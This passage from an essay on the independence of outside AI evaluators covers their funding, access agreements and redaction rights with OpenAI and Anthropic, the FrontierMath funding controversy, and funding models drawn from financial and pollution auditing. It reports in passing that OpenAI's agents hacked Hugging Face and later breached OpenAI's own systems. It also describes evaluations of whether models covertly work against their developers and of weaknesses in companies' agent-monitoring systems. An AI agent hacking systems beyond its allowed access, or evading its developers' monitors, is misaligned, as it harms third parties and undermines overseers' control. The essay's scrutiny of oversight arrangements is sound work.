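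Under these rules, evaluators still depend on clients renewing their contracts. Suppose an evaluator gets all its income from four clients that each pay $2 million a year. A client that dislikes a report still has to pay for it but can decline to renew its contract, and the evaluator then loses a quarter of its income. Apollo Research has at least shown that it doesn't always give a company a verdict. In February 2026 it declined to provide a formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6, according to its *Scheming research*. It also sells a software product called Watcher, which could make it less dependent on the companies it evaluates, unless they are also the buyers.

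Faculty, a British commercial evaluator, belongs to the consulting company Accenture, which has shareholders and yearly revenue of around $70 billion. In September 2026 Anthropic named Faculty as its first embedded evaluator, working inside the company. Faculty could easily survive losing one evaluation contract. But Accenture also earns money by helping businesses adopt AI, and it announced a partnership with Anthropic in December 2025. A harsh report from Faculty could therefore hurt a product that its parent company helps to sell.

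### What METR will and won't accept

METR takes no payment from AI companies for its assessments and says it has never accepted funding from them. It also refuses donations from employees of frontier companies, including gifts made through someone else. A small part of its income comes from a contract to give technical help to the European AI Office. The rest comes from donors such as Schmidt Sciences, the Packard Foundation, the Astralis Foundation and individuals at the trading firm Jane Street.

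METR's ban on donations from company employees is stricter than its earlier position. In an older fundraising note, METR was open to gifts from company staff, as long as the donors were not senior decision-makers and staff donations made up less than half of its funding. The change matters because Anthropic's employees may soon give away billions of dollars, and METR will not accept any of that money from donors who still work there.

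The ban doesn't cover investors. METR has received money from Schmidt Sciences and on the recommendation of the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Two of the donors behind them, Eric Schmidt and Jaan Tallinn, were early investors in Anthropic. Neither needs METR's approval to make money from those shares, and there is no sign that either has tried to influence a report. But while the ban stops METR from accepting $5,000 from an Anthropic engineer, it does little about a donor whose stake in the company could be thousands of times larger.

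METR's conflict-of-interest policy commits it to reducing conflicts where it can and disclosing the others in the reports they affect. This matters because METR hires from AI companies, and former employees may still hold shares they can't yet sell. An evaluator who hopes for a job at OpenAI also has a conflict that no rule about donations can prevent, since they have a reason not to annoy the company.

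METR accepts free model access and usage credits, both for its general research and for evaluations. The credits are valuable, but METR could probably afford to buy them. It can get access to an unreleased model only from the company that made it.

### Six days at OpenAI

METR's best-known investigation depended on OpenAI's permission. After OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI let three researchers examine the agents' behaviour. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra worked for METR, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research was a METR contractor.

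Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) describe their arrangement with OpenAI in unusual detail in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. OpenAI first gave them two days on its premises, then invited them back twice, partly because their draft reports had pointed out gaps in the data, for a total of six days. They took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free credits, less than 1% of the $71 million METR had just raised.

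OpenAI set the period the researchers could examine, 26 June to 13 July. The scope excluded earlier incidents during training, a later breach of OpenAI's own systems, the company's internal investigation and its plans to prevent a repeat. The researchers could describe the general terms of their work, but OpenAI could redact any other non-public information. Their private report to the company quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning. OpenAI allowed 30 in the public version, so the researchers paraphrased some of the others.

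According to a statement at the top of the report, OpenAI redacted nothing important to the conclusions except where the text notes it. This is useful because readers learn whether the evaluators think something important is missing, even if they can't learn what it is.

The researchers had far more material than three people could read, so they left much of the analysis to AI agents they considered unreliable. They used OpenAI's credits to run this analysis, which suggests that the company under investigation also supplied the models used to analyze the evidence.

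Wijk and two colleagues knew that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders after the next serious incident. In a footnote, they write that this "impacted judgment calls" as they drafted, edited and redacted the report, although they stand by its conclusions. The prospect of being shut out influenced their writing even though nobody threatened them and money played no part. They also changed the report's structure, emphasis and tone after OpenAI commented on it.

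When METR tested OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol in June, OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its post. METR (2026) reported that it had not changed its conclusions or tone as a result. The two sides had an informal understanding that the review was only about confidential information. But METR warned that OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information, and it told readers not to treat the evaluation as robust oversight.

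That right came from OpenAI's usual contracts. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) includes excerpts from agreements with its assessors. Under one of these agreements, its terms, the outputs of an unreleased model, and any work the assessor produces using the model are all confidential, so the assessor's own findings are confidential from the start. OpenAI says it reviews publications for confidentiality and accuracy, offers to pay all its assessors, and never makes payment depend on the result.

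### Anthropic's three tiers

In October 2026, Anthropic gave six METR staff company computers, office space and internal tools roughly equivalent to those of its own risk assessment teams. Anthropic's employees may talk to the METR staff almost as they would to colleagues. Customer data, legally privileged information and the design of the models remain off limits, Reuters reported.

METR is the only evaluator with this much access. Anthropic's scheme has three tiers:

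| Tier | Access | Can the evaluator publish without approval? |
|---|---|---|
| First (SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit) | Enough for a narrow investigation | No |
| Second | More information | Yes, apart from redactions |
| Third (METR) | Close to an employee's | Yes, apart from redactions |

Anthropic can't veto METR's findings about its risks, incidents or practices. It can demand redactions only in narrow categories that the two sides defined beforehand. METR may then say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted information. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) quotes Anthropic's announcement on this point.

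The right to object makes unfair redactions riskier for the company. Suppose METR finds that a monitoring system failed 30 times in a month, and Anthropic removes the number because it would reveal how many agents the company runs. METR could write that it disagrees with the redaction and that the number is important. Readers still wouldn't know how many times the system failed, but journalists and lawmakers would know to ask about it.

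Anthropic also listed four conditions that an evaluator of frontier models should meet: expertise, economic and operational independence, sufficient access, and freedom to publish. An evaluator in the first tier can't meet the last condition, because it needs Anthropic's approval to publish. Anthropic told Reuters that it reserves the right of approval with new evaluators while the two sides get to know each other. This is a reasonable way to protect secrets at the start, but it makes a new evaluator's freedom to publish depend on gaining the trust of the company it is examining.

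METR's terms are much better than the strict editorial control that both companies were still seeking on 5 October, according to Reuters' sources. Anthropic partly disputes the sources' account. In September, Dario Amodei had said that evaluators should be able to publish their main findings "without editorial control". One of the sources said Anthropic had become more flexible with some evaluators by 8 October.

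The companies were also considering having their own employees watch the evaluators, and barring anyone embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. Both measures would protect trade secrets. But an employee who wants to report a problem might not do so in front of a colleague. And if the second rule applied to whole organisations, an evaluator could work with only one company at a time, and would have far more to lose by quarrelling with it.

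The day before Anthropic's announcement, METR had proposed its own terms, including private interviews with staff and prompt publication. More than 200 researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, had already signed a letter asking that evaluators control their findings and be protected from retaliation. These terms would still leave Anthropic to pick its evaluators. It chose METR, Faculty and SecureBio, and it can decide not to choose them again.

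So far METR doesn't seem to have flattered anyone. In March 2026 it published new weaknesses that one of its staff had found in Anthropic's system for monitoring agents inside the company. It did the same for OpenAI's system in October. But both companies had invited the tests, and a company can more easily accept a weakness it can fix than a conclusion that it should stop training a model.

### What OpenAI agreed to in November

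The agreements OpenAI signed on 16 November give evaluators less than the employee-like access Sam Altman had promised, and the terms vary by evaluator. The table draws on summaries by thezvi and Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos* (2026).

| Evaluator | What it examines | Some of the limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months; OpenAI chooses which employees they can interview |
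| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Narrower than METR had proposed; a second assessment depends on further talks |
| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks; no public results about models that OpenAI only uses internally |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Findings mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

These terms improve on OpenAI's 2025 contracts in one important way. OpenAI agreed not to ask Apollo to redact a finding simply because it is unfavourable. Apollo can publish its own conclusions and explain how redactions affect them. METR can also decide what to look for within the training run it examines.

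OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty. Apollo can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a team ignored a warning, and OpenAI refuses to confirm this and withholds the relevant records as trade secrets. Apollo could say that OpenAI had declined to confirm something, but not what the engineer had said.

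Having managers choose the interviewees makes this worse. OpenAI's employees already had a reason to be careful with outsiders after October's dismissals, and those their managers choose may be even more careful.

Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) adds that in many cases OpenAI approves the members of the evaluation teams. The magazine discloses that its parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright, which is a conflict of interest. But the limits it describes come from the published announcements, so readers can check them.

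A bigger gap is that none of the first assessments checks whether OpenAI keeps its own safety promises, as thezvi points out. Transluce may come closest to doing this in early 2027, when it plans to study how test results affect the decision to release a model.

Goodfire's role is closer to a contractor's than to an inspector's. The Information reported that OpenAI had considered buying the start-up for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The refusal counts in Goodfire's favour, but the episode shows that a for-profit evaluator's owners may one day want to sell it to a company it has examined, a conflict that METR can't have.

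### FrontierMath and the funder nobody mentioned

Even an honest evaluator can fail to disclose who paid for its work. In November 2024 the research group Epoch AI released FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems that it had commissioned from dozens of mathematicians. Epoch did not disclose that OpenAI had paid for the work until 20 December, the day OpenAI announced that its new model o3 had solved about 25% of the problems. Earlier models had solved about 2%.

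Some of the mathematicians had not known who was paying. OpenAI also had access to most of the problems and their solutions, which the original announcement did not disclose. A company with that access could train its model on the problems, or choose the version of the model that does best on them.

Tamay Besiroglu, one of Epoch's leaders, replied in January 2025 that the group had made a mistake. Besiroglu said that its contract had prevented it from revealing the partnership until around the launch of o3, and that it should have negotiated harder to be open with the contributors. According to Besiroglu, OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems, and Epoch was holding back a separate set for independent checks.

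When Epoch tested the public version of o3 in April, it solved only about 10% of the problems. The public version was a different model, OpenAI had probably let the earlier one use more computing power, and the two tests used different sets of problems, so the lower score doesn't show that OpenAI cheated. But the secrecy made an innocent explanation harder to believe. Epoch had to defend both the benchmark and its own conduct, although nobody had shown that any of the problems were flawed.

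A policy of disclosing conflicts would not have been enough, because the failure began with a confidentiality clause. Epoch would have had to refuse the contract or insist on different terms. OpenAI's 2025 contract excerpts still treated the terms of an agreement as confidential, but before starting its Hugging Face investigation, METR negotiated the right to describe the terms of that work.

### Who should pay, and who should choose?

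Financial auditing has long faced the same problem, because companies usually choose and pay their own auditors. The accounting firm Arthur Andersen audited the American energy company Enron while also earning millions of dollars from it in consulting fees. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) argues that Andersen ignored wrongdoing at Enron because it did not want to upset a valuable client. Enron collapsed in 2001, and Andersen's auditing business followed the next year.

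Koivula and Tlaie also write that research on auditing has found a systematic bias towards results that managers like. Their article is a short opinion piece, and Enron is an extreme case. But AI evaluators may be under more pressure than accountants, who can point to detailed rules when a client objects. AI evaluators have few agreed standards and must often judge whether a risk is "low".

After the Enron scandal, the United States banned auditors from selling most consulting services to the companies they audit and created a public board to inspect auditors. Companies still choose and pay their auditors. A similar rule for AI evaluators would raise questions about Accenture's two roles at Anthropic but would not affect Apollo's fees.

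The case for charging AI companies for their own evaluations is that they create the risk and can afford to pay for checking it. Fees also let new evaluators enter the field without first persuading a philanthropist to fund them. The main objection, which Andersen illustrates, is that an evaluator that depends on repeat business has a reason to please its clients, even if no single payment depends on the result.

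METR relies on donations, so it has no company funding to lose if it upsets a company it examines. Koivula and Tlaie object that philanthropy is unpredictable and too small to support a whole industry. The $71 million donated to METR has since weakened the second objection in its case, but most evaluators are far less well known. The suspicion that donors reward researchers for raising alarm also applies to evaluators.

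Koivula and Tlaie propose that AI companies pay into a common fund, which would select and pay the evaluators. They suggest a levy of 0.05% of what each company invests in general-purpose AI, or $50 million for a company that invests $100 billion. Evaluators would have to rotate after a set period and would have a protected way to report interference.

The best evidence for this idea comes from pollution audits. Esther Duflo and three other economists ran a two-year experiment with factories in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories normally chose and paid their own environmental auditors. Those auditors tended to report emissions just below the legal limit, even when the true level was higher. For some factories, the economists assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central pool and had other people repeat some of the measurements. These auditors reported more truthfully, and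 the factories then polluted less. The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much the central pool would achieve on its own.

The main objection to a levy is that the companies could end up running the fund. Koivula and Tlaie want an independent nonprofit to run it and cite the original management of the AI Safety Fund as a precedent, but the companies' association has since taken over the AI Safety Fund. If the levy were voluntary, a company that disliked the fund's choice of evaluator could also stop paying. A law could fix both problems by making payment compulsory and keeping the companies off the board.

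Anthropic compared its arrangement with METR to banking, where public supervisors station examiners inside the largest banks. The comparison is flattering, because a bank can't choose its examiners, send them away or negotiate what they may see. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs said that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab" and that large banks also get whole teams of examiners with decades of practice.

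Governments would have to compete with METR for scarce experts, usually with lower salaries, and their inspectors may hope to work for the companies later. A government that wants its national AI industry to win could also discourage its inspectors from finding problems. Public ownership also achieves little without legal powers. The UK AI Security Institute is a state body with a large technical staff, but it still got less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

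Existing rules give outside evaluators only limited help. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for them to have "appropriate" access but doesn't define the term. In the United States, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and AI executives signed in September 2026, includes independent evaluation but doesn't specify how it should work. Trump called the accord "morally binding", so a company that broke it would apparently face no legal penalty.

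Public inspection is the only one of the four models that could remove the need for the company's permission, and it would require a law giving inspectors a right of entry. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Brief independent investigation* wanted AI investigators to have the kind of access that the US National Transportation Safety Board has after a plane crash, by law if companies won't agree to it. Such a law could at first cover only incidents above a certain severity and leave routine tests to voluntary agreements. The investigators could even come from METR, and they would not have to wonder, as Wijk and colleagues did, whether a harsh report would keep them out of the next investigation.
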